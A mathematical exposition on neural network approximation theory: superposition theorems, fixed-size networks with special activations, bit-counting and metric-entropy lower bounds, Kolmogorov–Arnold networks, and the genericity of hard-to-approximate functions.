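High-dimensional functions remain hard to approximate despite the theorem, because g can be extremely irregular. Suppose that the slope of g never exceeded some K for any f in the Lipschitz class. The bump family contains 2^(N^d) functions with bumps of full height, and any two of them differ by 1/N at some point. The corresponding functions g must then differ by at least 1/((2d + 1)N) somewhere. But at most about 2^(C·K·d·N) functions of one variable with slope at most K can differ pairwise by this much, for some constant C. K must therefore be at least of order N^(d−1)/d. When d is 2 or more, this bound grows without limit as N increases, so no fixed K works for every f.

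### An activation that contains a list of functions

The superposition theorem reduces the problem to finding an activation that lets a few units approximate every continuous function of one variable. Petersen and Zech describe a simple one. The polynomials with rational coefficients can be numbered p₀, p₁, p₂, …, and every continuous function on [0,1] is arbitrarily close to one of them. Their activation σ satisfies σ(x + 2i) = p_i(x) for x in [0,1], with straight lines joining these pieces. A single unit with bias 2i therefore computes p_i. The bias gives the polynomial's position in the list and contains everything the network stores about the target. The VC bounds for piecewise polynomial activations do not apply, because σ has infinitely many pieces, whose degrees have no upper bound.

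Maiorov and Pinkus had constructed a smoother activation in 1999. It is infinitely differentiable and strictly increasing, and it rises from 0 to 1 like a sigmoid. Three units suffice to approximate any continuous function h on [0,1]:

h(t) ≈ a₁σ(t − 3) + a₂σ(t + 1) + a₃σ(t + m).

The first two terms are linear on [0,1], and the whole number m determines which entry of the list is used. Substituting such sums for g and the χ_i in the superposition theorem gives a network with two hidden layers. Pinkus (1999), in *Approximation theory of the MLP model in neural networks*, uses 2d + 1 units in the first layer and 4d + 3 in the second for every continuous target and every error tolerance.

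In his formula, however, each second-layer unit has its own 2d + 1 first-layer units. If every second-layer unit receives the outputs of all first-layer units, as in an ordinary feedforward network, the first layer may need up to (2d + 1)(4d + 3) units, which is 3,403 for twenty inputs. Pinkus calls the activation "rather pathological" and does not advocate its use.

The second hidden layer is necessary when there are at least two inputs. Each unit in the first hidden layer is constant along parallel planes, and Pinkus explains that the number of units in a network with one hidden layer limits its accuracy, whatever the activation function. This limit does not apply with one input. *Negative results for feedforward neural networks* reports that Guliyev and Ismailov constructed an infinitely differentiable sigmoidal activation function with which two hidden units can approximate every continuous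 function of one variable.

### Three weights for every function of one variable

Later constructions replaced these artificial activations with simple formulas. *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* gives an example with three weights that can approximate every continuous function on [0,1] to any accuracy:

g(x) = θ₁·cos(θ₂·cos(⌊θ₃x⌋)).

The floor function ⌊t⌋ rounds t down. Yarotsky used the argument that explains this example in his proof for other activations.

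The weight θ₃ sets the grid. If θ₃ = N, the floor function returns the number n of the cell that contains x. The weight θ₁ sets the scale and must be at least as large as the largest absolute value of the target. After division by θ₁, the target has some value y_n between −1 and 1 in each cell, up to a small variation within the cell. A single number θ₂ must then satisfy

cos(θ₂·cos n) ≈ y_n for all n = 0, 1, …, N.

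Such a θ₂ exists because cos 0, cos 1, …, cos N are rationally independent, which means that no sum of integer multiples of them is zero unless every multiple is zero. This independence follows from the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem. As θ₂ increases, each angle θ₂·cos n moves round a circle at a different speed. By Kronecker's theorem, rational independence implies that these angles together come arbitrarily close to every combination of positions.

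With θ₃ = 2.9 there are three cells, with speeds 1, 0.540 and −0.416. At θ₂ = 24π, the angles have completed 12, 6.48 and 4.99 turns, so if θ₁ = 1, the network's values in the three cells are about 1, −0.99 and 1. Changing θ₂ to 22π makes them about 1, 0.94 and −0.88. The grid and the scale contain almost no information about the target, so θ₂ must encode its whole shape.

Finding θ₂ is hard even with exact arithmetic. For each cell, at most about a fifth of angles have a cosine within 0.1 of the required value. As θ₂ varies over the real line, the angles for different cells behave like independent random numbers, so with 100 cells, fewer than one in 10^68 values of θ₂ are suitable. Yarotsky describes the search as infeasible in practice even for fairly small numbers of cells.

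### Fixed networks with many inputs

With the floor function, the same idea extends to d inputs without the superposition theorem. The expression

1 + the sum over k of (N + 1)^(k−1)·⌊Nx_k⌋

gives every cell of the grid its own whole number, and one further weight can then encode the values in all the cells. Yarotsky proved that the floor function together with any analytic function that is not a polynomial yields a fixed architecture with a number of units of order d. A continuous activation cannot turn a continuous range of inputs into isolated whole numbers. For the sine and arcsine, Yarotsky therefore splits a function of one variable into four parts, each of which is zero near the places where the cell number changes. He then uses the superposition theorem, which raises the number of units to order d².

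*On Explicit Super-Expressive Approximation for Neural Networks* uses the Chinese remainder theorem to store the target's values in one whole number. It labels the cells with whole numbers, no two of which share a factor greater than 1, and rounds the target's value in each cell to a whole-number code. By the theorem, some whole number leaves each cell's code as the remainder when divided by that cell's label. For example, if three cells have the labels 5, 7 and 8 and the codes 3, 1 and 4, the number 148 works. The network finds the label of the cell that contains x, divides the stored number by it and converts the remainder into a value. The network has depth 5 and a width of d or 4, whichever is larger.

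A single continuous activation is also enough to avoid the bound. Shen, Yang and Zhang (2021), in *Deep Network Approximation*, use one that equals the distance from t to the nearest even number when t ≥ 0, and t/(1 + |t|) when t < 0. For d inputs, their network has 11 hidden layers of 36d(2d + 1) units each, and only 5,437(d + 1)(2d + 1) of its weights need to be nonzero. With twenty inputs, about 4.7 million nonzero weights are therefore enough to approximate any continuous function to within any error. A ReLU network needs at least 3.45 million weights for an error of 0.1 on the Lipschitz class alone, and this number grows without limit as the error shrinks.

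With one more layer, Shen and colleagues' network can reproduce certain classification rules exactly, provided the classes occupy separate closed regions. *Sobolev Approximation by Fixed-Size Neural Networks with Arbitrary Accuracy* (2026) extends the approximation result to the target's slopes as well as its values, for targets with bounded second derivatives. Shen and colleagues warn of a "curse of memory", because the weights may need a precision that is exponential in d.

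Training may also fail to find suitable weights. Yarotsky constructed another activation that lets a fixed architecture approximate any continuous function. This activation is increasing and bounded and has a continuous derivative, so the lower bound for gradient descent with smooth activations applies to the network. With fewer than 5^d weights, the network has an error of at least 0.1 on some Lipschitz function after a fixed number of training steps, even though better weights exist for that function.

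### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) extends the form of the superposition theorem to any number of layers. Each connection applies a trainable function of one variable, and each unit only adds its inputs. In the version Liu and coauthors introduced, these functions are mainly splines, which are piecewise polynomials. A spline of degree q on G intervals has G + q adjustable coefficients.

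Liu and coauthors claimed that KANs beat the curse of dimensionality on targets with smooth decompositions. Suppose a KAN of some fixed shape represents the target exactly, with a smooth function on every connection. Replacing each function with a spline gives an error of order G^(−(q+1)). The total number of coefficients P is proportional to G for large G, so with cubic splines the error is of order P^(−4), and the exponent does not depend on d. On five functions with known smooth decompositions, their trained KANs approached this rate, while ordinary networks improved more slowly and levelled off.

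The result therefore depends on the target having a smooth decomposition. The superposition theorem provides a decomposition for every continuous function, but g may be far too irregular for splines to approximate efficiently. Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, note that Liu and coauthors acknowledged that KANs cannot escape the curse on general smoothness classes. They then proved a lower bound for spline KANs of any depth on the class of smoothness r:

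P ≥ c·(ε₀/ε)^(d/(4r)) whenever ε ≤ ε₀.

ε₀ depends only on r, and c depends only on the degree of the splines. Since neither changes with d, the number of coefficients grows exponentially with d at every fixed error below ε₀.

The proof converts the KAN into an ordinary network. A spline of degree q is a weighted sum of shifted copies of max(0, t)^q, so a small network with this activation can compute the function on each connection. Joining these networks into fully connected layers produces a network with at most order P² weights. Its VC dimension is therefore at most of order P⁴, and it must be at least N^d.

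Applying Goldberg and Jerrum's bound directly to the KAN gives a larger exponent. If the points where the polynomial pieces meet are fixed in advance, evaluating a KAN with splines of a given degree takes a number of steps proportional to P. The VC dimension is therefore at most of order P², so P must be at least of order ε^(−d/(2r)). This exponent matches Wang and coauthors' upper bound on the error, which Ni and colleagues quote as order P^(−2r/d). By this measure, spline KANs have the same fastest rate as ReLU networks.

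The theorem by Ni and colleagues covers only splines, though it allows their polynomial pieces to meet at any points. It excludes multiplication units and non-spline functions, including the SiLU term t/(1 + e^(−t)) that Liu and coauthors add to each connection. SiLU is Pfaffian, so the method of Karpinski and Macintyre should still lead to exponential growth, with a smaller exponent. With sines on the connections, no such bound is possible, because two layers can compute sin(b·sin x), and adjusting b alone is enough for this function to shatter any set of points whose sines are rationally independent.

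Ni and colleagues also re-examined the experiments. For four of the five test functions, they built spline KANs from the known decompositions and converted them into ordinary networks with the activation max(0, t)³. The converted networks computed the same functions, although with more weights. This suggests that the plateau in the original experiments came from training rather than a limit on what ordinary networks can represent. Further tests used sums of squares with 16 inputs as targets. KANs had a large advantage when each square involved one input and a much smaller one when the squares mixed several inputs. With very few parameters, ordinary networks usually did better on the mixed targets.

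### Transformers

The 1989 theorem also covers transformers, which process a sequence of vectors, called tokens, and combine them through attention, which computes weighted averages using exponentials and division. Here d is the number of values in the whole input sequence. For ten tokens of two numbers each, d = 20, so continuous weight selection requires 5^20 weights, as in any other architecture with twenty inputs.

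The limits on Pfaffian functions still apply if the weights may depend discontinuously on the target function. Exponentials, sums and quotients with positive denominators are all Pfaffian, so with the usual activations, the output of a transformer with a fixed architecture can change sign only a limited number of times along any line, and the transformer cannot approximate every continuous function. Karpinski and Macintyre's method extends to general Pfaffian formulas and gives a VC dimension that is polynomial in the number of weights and the sequence length. The number of weights needed to approximate the Lipschitz class must therefore still grow exponentially with d.

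Some transformers have no information about token order, so they can only approximate target functions that do not depend on it. Bumps in cells that differ only in token order must then have the same height, which leaves fewer independent bumps. For ten tokens of two numbers each and five grid cells per axis, the number of independent bumps falls from 9.5 × 10^13 to 131,128,140. With this token size and grid, the number grows like the 24th power of the sequence length rather than exponentially.

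## How many bits must a network store?

To approximate every function in the Lipschitz class with an error below 0.1, a network must store at least 5^d bits in its weights. This bound holds for every depth, every rule for selecting weights and every activation function, including the special ones that let a network of fixed size approximate any continuous function. Such a network has few weights, so some of them need an enormous number of digits.

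### Counting functions

With every bump at its full height of 1/(2N), the bump family contains 2^(N^d) functions, one for each choice of signs. Any two of them differ by 1/N at the centre of some cell. If one function g were less than 1/(2N) away from both, then by the triangle inequality they would differ by less than 1/N everywhere. So no two of these functions can share an approximation with error below 1/(2N).

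An architecture that can approximate every function in the class to this accuracy must be able to produce at least 2^(N^d) different functions. If its weights take up B bits in total, they have at most 2^B settings. Each setting produces one function, so B ≥ N^d.

As in the 1989 theorem, B includes only what changes with the target. The argument also covers layouts that vary with the target, provided that B includes the bits that describe the layout. Fewer than 2^n strings are shorter than n bits, so at least one of any 2^n different functions needs a description of n bits or more.

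With N = 5, an error below 0.1 requires 5^d bits. A model with 10^12 weights of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10^13 bits, which is more than 5^18 (about 3.8 × 10^12) but less than 5^19 (about 1.9 × 10^13). For every d of 19 or more, the Lipschitz class therefore contains a function that no setting of the model's weights can approximate with error below 0.1. Each extra input multiplies the requirement by five, so a thousand times as much storage raises the threshold only from 19 inputs to 24.

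The same counting argument applies to F_d, the class of functions whose derivatives of every order are at most 1. There are 2^⌊d/2⌋ corners of the cube where, for every assignment of the values 1 and −1, some function in F_d takes those values. Any two of these functions with different assignments differ by 2 at some corner, so they cannot share an approximation with error below 1. Distinguishing all of them therefore takes at least 2^⌊d/2⌋ bits. Once d reaches 88, this exceeds the model's 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so the model's worst-case error over F_d cannot be lower than that of the constant 0.

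Such a model may still succeed at the tasks people give it, because it has to represent only one function or a limited range of functions. A function that its designers fix in advance needs no adjustable bits. The count rules out a network that can represent any Lipschitz function of its inputs. For the 784 pixel values of a 28-by-28 image, such a network would need 5^784 bits, or about 10^548. If networks reach small uniform errors on images, their targets must come from a far smaller class.

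### Metric entropy

The metric entropy of a class of functions at accuracy ε is the smallest n such that some list of 2^n functions contains an approximation within ε of every function in the class. For a given ε, it depends only on the class and the error measure. No method that stores fewer than n bits can approximate every function in the class to within ε.

Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov showed that the metric entropy of functions of smoothness r, at uniform error ε, is of order ε^(−d/r) when d is fixed. The bumps give the lower bound. For the Lipschitz class, the path encoding from the two-grid construction gives the upper bound when applied to a single grid with spacing 1/K. At each step along the path, the rounded value of f rises, falls or stays the same.

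Recording one of three cases takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits. About 1.6·K^d bits, plus a few for the first value, therefore determine f to within an error of order 1/K. Storing every rounded value separately would take about log₂ K bits per point.

Birman and Solomyak found the same order, ε^(−d/r), when both the bound on the derivatives and the error use root-mean-square averages instead of maxima. Mao and Xu, in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, use this result as the benchmark for comparing networks with older methods.

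### Many short weights or a few long ones

If an architecture has W weights of b bits each, the counting argument requires W·b ≥ N^d, so W·b must be at least of order ε^(−d/r). For twenty inputs and an error below 0.1 on the Lipschitz class, the total is about 9.5 × 10^13 bits, which can be divided in different ways:

| Bits per weight | Smallest number of weights the count allows |
|---|---|
| 16 | 6.0 × 10^12 |
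| 64 | 1.5 × 10^12 |
| 28 million | about 3.4 million |
| 9.5 × 10^13 | 1 |

The third row is close to the minimum of 3.45 million weights that any ReLU network needs for this task, according to the VC dimension bound. A network that small would need about 3.5 megabytes for each weight. The last row is possible only with special activations, and its single weight would take up about 12 terabytes. If the weights are exact real numbers, counting bits gives no lower bound on the number of weights, because one real number can hold infinitely many bits, as *The Information-Theoretic Benefit of Shared Representations under Orthogonality Constraints* (2026) points out.

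This trade-off explains why the faster rates, which require weights that change discontinuously with the target, also require many bits per weight. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk calculated the bits per weight for each of their methods. Methods with continuous weights use on the order of ε^(−d/r) weights, and on the order of log(1/ε) bits per weight are enough. A deep ReLU network with error W^(−p) has only about ε^(−1/p) weights that encode the target, so each must hold on the order of ε^(−(d/r − 1/p)) bits. Their network with a periodic activation stores the whole target in one weight of about ε^(−d/r)·log(1/ε) bits.

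*Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity* (2026) applies the same count to networks that have a fixed number of units and store the target function in one integer. It shows that, for any fixed architecture with rational weights, the number of bits must grow at least as fast as the metric entropy.

### The first bit bounds for networks

Bölcskei, Grohs, Kutyniok and Petersen introduced this kind of lower bound for neural networks in *Optimal Approximation with Sparsely Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2017), and Petersen and Voigtlaender refined it in *Optimal approximation of piecewise smooth functions using deep ReLU neural networks* (2017). Both papers count only the nonzero weights. One can write such a network as a bit string by listing each nonzero weight with the two units it connects, which takes on the order of W·(b + log W) bits.

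If b, the number of bits per weight, is of order log(1/ε), a class with metric entropy of order ε^(−s) therefore needs at least on the order of ε^(−s)/log(1/ε) nonzero weights. For functions of d variables with smoothness r, s = d/r. Up to the logarithm, this matches the bound DeVore, Howard and Micchelli obtained in 1989 by assuming that the weights depend continuously on the target function, an assumption not needed here.

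Petersen and Voigtlaender were mainly interested in functions that classify, which jump from 0 to 1 across a surface. Such a surface is the graph of a function of d − 1 variables, and β denotes the smoothness of that function. Two of these classifiers have a root-mean-square distance of ε when the volume between their surfaces is ε². One must therefore know the surface to within about ε² on average, which takes on the order of (ε²)^(−(d−1)/β) bits. Petersen and Voigtlaender proved that every network needs at least

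W ≥ C·ε^(−2(d−1)/β) / log₂(1/ε)

nonzero weights for this class, if each weight has at most a constant times log₂(1/ε) bits.

The theorem allows any activation with σ(0) = 0. Under this condition, a unit with no nonzero incoming weights or bias outputs zero and can be deleted, so the number of nonzero weights limits the size of the network. The exponent provably cannot be improved even for one suitably chosen classifier, which may depend on the activation and on how the weights are encoded.

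They also constructed ReLU networks with on the order of ε^(−2(d−1)/β) nonzero weights, each of which can be stored in few bits. Their depth depends on d and β but not on ε. A similar construction approximates functions of smoothness r to root-mean-square error ε with on the order of ε^(−d/r) weights. Both constructions match the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor.

Petersen and Voigtlaender give two reasons for the limit on precision. Networks used in practice must fit in a computer's memory. Also, without some limit, no lower bound could hold for all activation functions, because networks using the one that Maiorov and Pinkus constructed need only a fixed number of weights.

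For many activations, a limit on the size of the weights can replace the limit on precision. *Optimal Approximation with Sparsely Connected Deep Neural Networks* shows that if the activation is Lipschitz, the depth is fixed and no weight exceeds a power of 1/ε, then rounding each weight to order log(1/ε) bits has little effect on the output. *Deep Neural Network Approximation Theory* (2019) extends the lower bound to networks whose depth grows like a power of log W and whose weights grow at most like a power of W. The bound does not apply to the deep ReLU networks with the faster rates, because their depth grows like a power of W.

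### How much precision is useful

A deeper network can amplify rounding errors more. Ou, Schenkel and Bölcskei (2024), in *Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks*, estimated this effect for networks with one input and weights between −1 and 1. If the L hidden layers have at most H units each and rounding changes no weight by more than δ, the output changes by at most

(L + 1)·(H + 1)^(L+1)·δ.

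With three hidden layers of 100 units each, 35 binary places are enough to keep the change below 0.01. With 100 hidden layers of the same width, the same estimate gives 685 places.

Ou and colleagues then determined how the smallest worst-case error on the Lipschitz class with one input depends on the number b of binary places. The number of weights W in their networks is of order H²L, and the error behaves in three different ways:

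| Precision b | Smallest worst-case error |
|---|---|
| below order (log H)/L | falls exponentially in L·b |
| between the two limits | of order 1/(W·b) |
| above order L·log H | of order 1/(W·L·log H), up to a logarithmic factor in L |

At very low precision, the network's output is too coarse. Every layer multiplies by numbers with b binary places, so at x = 1 the output is a multiple of 2^(−(L+1)b). With one hidden layer and b = 2, the output there is a multiple of 1/16, so it differs from the constant function 1/32 by at least 1/32. This range of low precisions disappears when L is larger than a constant times log H.

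In the middle range of precision, the error is within a constant factor of the metric entropy limit, so the network wastes at most a constant fraction of its storage. At high precision, the VC dimension becomes the limit, and further digits barely reduce the error. A shallow network reaches this point after on the order of log H digits, whereas a deep network can use many more. For a fixed number of bits in total and per weight, deeper networks therefore use their storage efficiently over a wider range of precision.

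Reaching the entropy limit required changing bit extraction, because the usual version has weights that grow exponentially with depth. In base 2, 0.1000 and 0.0111 are almost equal, so reading the first digit takes a very steep ramp. Ou and colleagues write the same digits in base 3 instead. A string that starts with 1 is then at least 1/3, and one that starts with 0 is at most 1/6, so a ramp of fixed slope can tell them apart.

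They also showed that extra depth can make up for less precise weights. Any network can be replaced by one that computes exactly the same function using weights with 1/k as many digits. The new network is up to 16 times as wide and k + 2 times as deep, so reducing the number of digits to a quarter makes it six times as deep. The bound on its storage grows by at most a factor of 768.

### Comparing methods in bits

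Mao and Xu converted known error rates for several methods from parameters to bits. In the table, n is the total number of bits. The errors are root-mean-square errors, and the table omits constant factors:

| Method and target class | Error with W parameters | Error with n bits | Entropy limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials, r derivatives | W^(−r/d) | (n/log n)^(−r/d) | n^(−r/d) |
| Shallow ReLU networks, Barron class | W^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)) | (n/log n)^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)) | n^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)) |
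| Deep ReLU networks, r derivatives | W^(−2r/d) | n^(−2r/(3d)) | n^(−r/d) |

The Barron class consists of averages of single ReLU units with a bounded total weight, and their limits. Neural networks approximate it with an error rate that barely depends on d. Mao and Xu attribute this rate to the class, although people often cite it as an advantage of neural networks. The class has metric entropy of the same order as functions with (d + 3)/2 derivatives, or 11.5 for twenty inputs. For functions with that many derivatives, a linear method that fixes the inner weights of a shallow network in advance achieves the same rate.

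The first two methods need about log W bits for each of their W parameters, so counting bits instead of parameters adds only a logarithmic factor. Counting bits worsens the error rate of the deep networks much more. Their weights can be as large as 2^(CL) for some constant C, and if each of the L layers amplified a rounding error by that factor, the total amplification would be of order 2^(CL²). Mao and Xu therefore allow on the order of L² bits per weight. Since the width is fixed, W is proportional to L, so the total number of bits n is of order W³ and the error W^(−2r/d) becomes n^(−2r/(3d)).

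This is an upper bound on the error, so it does not show that deep networks use bits less efficiently than polynomials. Mao and Xu note that a better construction might improve the bound. For Lipschitz functions of one variable, their estimate gives an error of order n^(−2/3), whereas the deep networks of Ou and colleagues achieve order 1/n, even in the uniform norm. In that case, deep networks have no disadvantage in bits, but no advantage either, because the faster rate in W comes entirely from using more bits per weight.

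No method can beat the entropy limit, because n bits can specify only 2^n functions and metric entropy is already based on the best possible list of them. But some methods are still better than others, and adaptive meshes, for example, have an advantage over fixed linear spaces. Metric entropy also leaves out the time it takes to find the right bits and to compute the function from them.

Counting bits instead of parameters does not remove the curse of dimensionality for the Lipschitz class, because the metric entropy of this class grows exponentially with the dimension d at a fixed small error. Mao and Xu nevertheless write that "the fundamental limitation in approximation is not dimension", which is reasonable as a warning against comparing rates for classes of different sizes.

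### Formulas and programs

The entropy limit also applies outside neural networks. Vozmishchev (2026), in *Description Complexity Bounds for Analytic Approximations of Lipschitz Functions*, asked how many bits it takes to write down a formula that approximates a given function. The formulas combine variables and rational constants through addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and the exponential function. The targets have values between 0 and 1 and change by at most K times the largest difference in any coordinate. For fixed d and ε ≤ 1/36, the hardest target needs a formula whose length in bits is of order

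(K/ε)^d + log(1/ε).

The first term comes from bumps. The second is needed even for constant functions, because constants that are 3ε apart need different formulas. The lower bound holds for every language the formulas might be written in. For functions of one variable, Vozmishchev also proved it for the length of the shortest computer program that prints a suitable formula, so generating a long formula from a short program cannot avoid the limit.

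For the upper bound, Vozmishchev takes differences between neighbouring grid values along every axis, because a formula cannot follow a path of grid points as the earlier encoding does. After rounding, these differences are whole numbers of size at most 3·4^d, so each fits into 2d + 3 bits however small ε is. Only one grid value has to be stored in full, which avoids the factor of log(1/ε) that storing every value separately would add.

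The upper bound assumes that the language has a command for repeating a pattern. For one input, K = 2 and ε = 0.01, the same formula takes 1,878 bits with this command and 70,343 bits without it. It is unknown whether formulas without repetition always need an extra logarithmic factor. The constants in the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of more than 160^d, so the result determines how the length grows as ε shrinks but gives only a rough estimate of the length when the function has many inputs.

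## Are the functions that need huge networks rare?

Under natural probability distributions on the classes considered so far, almost every function is nearly as hard to approximate as the hardest one in its class. The functions that people want to compute may still all be exceptions.

A worst-case bound alone guarantees only that, for each number of weights W, some function has a large error, and this may be a different function for each W. For instance, a sum of N^d bumps is hard to approximate with an error just below the height of the bumps. But once a network is large enough to compute every bump separately, it needs only more accurate multiplication to reduce the error ε further, and W grows only like ln(1/ε). Goebbels (2022), in *On Sharpness of an Error Bound for Deep ReLU Network Approximation*, points out that a worst-case bound therefore leaves open whether the error for each individual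 function eventually falls faster than the bound.

### One function that stays hard

Yarotsky ruled this out in 2017 for a slightly weaker rate. For each d and r, he constructed one function of smoothness r for which the number of hidden ReLU units needed for error ε is not o(ε^(−d/(9r))). So the number of units stays above a constant times ε^(−d/(9r)) along some sequence of errors tending to zero, even if one designs a new architecture for each error.

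He started from his earlier result that for each small ε, some function needs at least order ε^(−d/(8r)) units in any architecture, and added up one such function for each of a rapidly shrinking sequence of errors ε₁, ε₂, …:

f = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

The coefficients shrink so fast that all terms after the k-th add up to at most ε_k. Suppose no single function is as hard to approximate as the theorem claims. Then a small network approximates f to within ε_k, and another approximates the first k − 1 terms. Placing the two networks side by side and subtracting their outputs gives a small network for a_k f_k, which contradicts the choice of f_k. The exponent drops from d/(8r) to d/(9r) because the small coefficient a_k makes a_k f_k easier to approximate than f_k. Any number above 8 could replace the 9.

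Giving each accuracy its own part of the cube leads to a stronger result for the Lipschitz class. For k = 1, 2, 3, …, take the small cube in which every coordinate lies between 2^(−k) and 2^(−k+1). Divide it into cells of side 2^(−qk), for a fixed whole number q ≥ 2, and put a bump of full height in each cell. As before, the sum of the bumps is in the Lipschitz class for any choice of signs, and a network that approximates it must reproduce the signs in every small cube whose bumps are higher than the error.

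It remains to choose signs that no small network can reproduce. By Goldberg and Jerrum's count, a ReLU architecture with W weights produces little more than 2^(4W²) sign patterns on m points. Allowing every possible layout multiplies this number by at most (W + d + 1)^(2W), which is tiny in comparison. The k-th cube has m = 2^((q−1)kd) bumps, so some pattern of signs there requires nearly ½√m weights in any layout. With these signs in every cube, the number of weights needed for the sum is at least of order

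ε^(−βd), where β = (1 − 1/q)/2,

and β is as close to ½ as we like if q is large. This holds for every small ε, because the bump heights in neighbouring cubes differ only by the fixed factor 2^q. A network with U hidden units has at most order U² weights, so the exponent for the number of units is close to d/4, compared with d/9 in Yarotsky's theorem.

Two other results concern networks of a given width and depth. *Deep Network Approximation Characterized by Number of Neurons* (2019) gives a single function whose error matches the worst-case rate for arbitrarily large networks, up to an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. Goebbels removes this loss for functions whose values at x and y differ by at most a constant times ‖x − y‖^α, with α < 1. He obtains one such function whose error is not o(n^(−2α/d)) for networks whose width is bounded and whose depth is proportional to n. The rate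 n^(−2α/d) is the fastest possible for the class.

Goebbels also adds up functions at finer and finer scales. To add their approximations without widening the network, he runs the subnetworks one after another, with 2d + 4 extra units in each layer to carry the inputs and the running total forward. His theorem excludes the Lipschitz case α = 1.

No exponential bound can hold for every function in the class, since the class includes constants. Yarotsky found a weaker bound, with an exponent that does not depend on d, for every twice continuously differentiable function that is not linear. A ReLU network with L hidden layers needs at least order ε^(−1/(2L)) units to approximate such a function within error ε, because each of the network's linear pieces can follow a curve only over a short distance.

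### Tossing a coin for every bump

We can measure how common hard functions are by choosing the sign of each of the m = N^d bumps with a fair coin toss, which makes all 2^m functions equally likely. The Sauer–Shelah lemma limits how many of them an architecture can approximate with error below 1/(2N). It states that the number of sign patterns an architecture with VC dimension v can produce on m points is at most the number of subsets of those points with v or fewer elements.

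The proof shows that any set of patterns shatters at least as many subsets as it has patterns, counting the empty subset. The case of one point is easy to check. For more points, split the patterns into two groups by their sign at the last point, then remove that point. By induction, each group shatters at least as many subsets of the remaining points as it has patterns. If both groups shatter the same subset S, the full set of patterns shatters both S and S with the last point added. The full set therefore shatters at least as many subsets as the two groups' counts combined. Since every shattered subset has at most v points, the lemma follows.

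If v is at most m/10, there are at most 2^(0.47m) such subsets, so the architecture can match at most a 2^(−0.53m) fraction of the sign patterns. With twenty inputs and N = 5, m is about 9.5 × 10^13. A ReLU architecture with a million weights has VC dimension at most about 8 × 10^12, which is less than a tenth of m. The probability that it can approximate the random function with error below 0.1 is therefore at most 2^(−5 × 10^13).

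Counting patterns directly, as in the previous construction, gives a similar result for larger networks. The probability that 4.8 million weights are enough is at most 2^(−3 × 10^12), even if we may choose the layout after seeing the function. The worst-case bound from the VC dimension was 3.45 million weights, so the known bound is no weaker for a typical function than for the hardest one.

One wrong bump is enough to make the uniform error large, but for most of the functions, networks with a million weights get many bumps wrong. At most 2^(0.92m) other sign patterns differ from a given pattern in a third of their signs or fewer, and these networks produce fewer than 2^(0.05m) patterns across all layouts. So for all but a fraction 2^(−0.03m) of the functions, every such network has the wrong sign at more than a third of the bump centres, compared with about half for random guessing.

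Shannon used the same kind of count in 1949 for electrical circuits that compute Boolean functions, which turn n bits into one. He counted relay contacts, but counting two-input gates is simpler. Each gate has one of 16 types, and each of its inputs comes from one of at most G + n places, so there are at most (16(G + n)²)^G circuits with G gates. For n = 20 and G = 26,214, this is less than 2^874,500, far fewer than the 2^1,048,576 Boolean functions of 20 bits. In general, almost all functions of n bits need at least about 2^n/(2n) gates. Since order 2^n/n gates are enough for every function, a typical Boolean function needs as many gates as the hardest one, up to a constant factor.

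Boolean functions also correspond to functions in F_d, the class of functions whose derivatives of every order are at most 1. Each Boolean function of ⌊d/2⌋ bits assigns 1 or −1 to each of the 2^⌊d/2⌋ corners used earlier. With a hundred inputs, almost all of the resulting functions need more than 16 million weights to approximate with an error below 1.

### Random functions at every scale

A coin-toss function with bumps of one size is hard only at one accuracy. Grohs, Klotz and Voigtlaender (2020), in *Phase Transitions in Rate Distortion Theory and Deep Learning*, constructed a probability distribution on the whole class of smoothness r that is hard at every small error. They measure the root-mean-square error, and their theorem first considers any method that stores a function in R bits. For every exponent q below d/r, there is a constant c > 0 such that the method reaches error ε on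 the random function with probability at most

2^(R − c·ε^(−q)) for all small ε.

The distribution does not depend on the storage method. If it did, the theorem would be trivial, because one could put all the probability on a single function that the method approximates badly.

The distribution uses random coefficients at all scales, so no ball of radius ε in the space of functions has probability above 2^(−c·ε^(−q)). A method with R bits has 2^R possible outputs, and it reaches error ε only if the random function lies in a ball of radius ε around one of them. Adding up the probabilities of these balls shows that this happens with probability at most 2^(R − c·ε^(−q)).

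If each of a network's W nonzero weights is stored in order (log W)² bits, the total number of bits R is at most of order W·(log W)², so the network almost certainly fails when W grows more slowly than ε^(−q). This holds for any activation with σ(0) = 0 and any procedure for finding the weights. For any rate slower than R^(−r/d), some method reaches that rate on all functions in the class, but every method misses any faster rate with probability 1. Grohs and colleagues call this change a phase transition.

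Maiorov, Meir and Ratsaby are credited with the first result of this kind. It covers sums of n functions that each depend on one linear combination of the inputs. Every network with n units in one hidden layer is such a sum. For a similar class of smooth functions, the error is at least c·n^(−r/(d−1)) with probability at least 1 − e^(−c·n^(d/(d−1))).

Exact real weights need a separate argument because they can hold unlimited information. For ReLU networks, it is enough to choose the signs in every small cube along the diagonal by coin toss. The probability that a network with slightly fewer than ½√m weights matches the signs in the k-th cube falls so quickly with k that the sum of these probabilities is finite. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability 1 the random function needs at least order ε^(−βd) weights for every sufficiently small ε.

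### What "generic" means

Topology has another way to express that almost all functions have a property. A set of functions is meagre if it is a countable union of closed sets that contain no ball, and a property is generic if it holds outside a meagre set. By Baire's theorem, a complete space, such as the continuous functions on the cube with the uniform norm, is never meagre.

Almira and Oikhberg (2010), in *Approximation schemes satisfying Shapiro's Theorem*, used Baire's theorem to study how slowly approximation errors can fall. Almira, Lopez-de-Teruel and colleagues (2018), in *Negative results for approximation using single layer and multilayer feedforward neural networks*, applied this theory to neural networks. They showed that for any sequence of ReLU network widths and depths, and any sequence of errors ε₁, ε₂, … that tends to zero, however slowly, there is a continuous function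 whose approximation error with the k-th width and depth is at least ε_k for every k. The same holds for other continuous activations made of finitely many polynomial pieces. For networks with one hidden layer and at least two inputs, it holds for every continuous activation.

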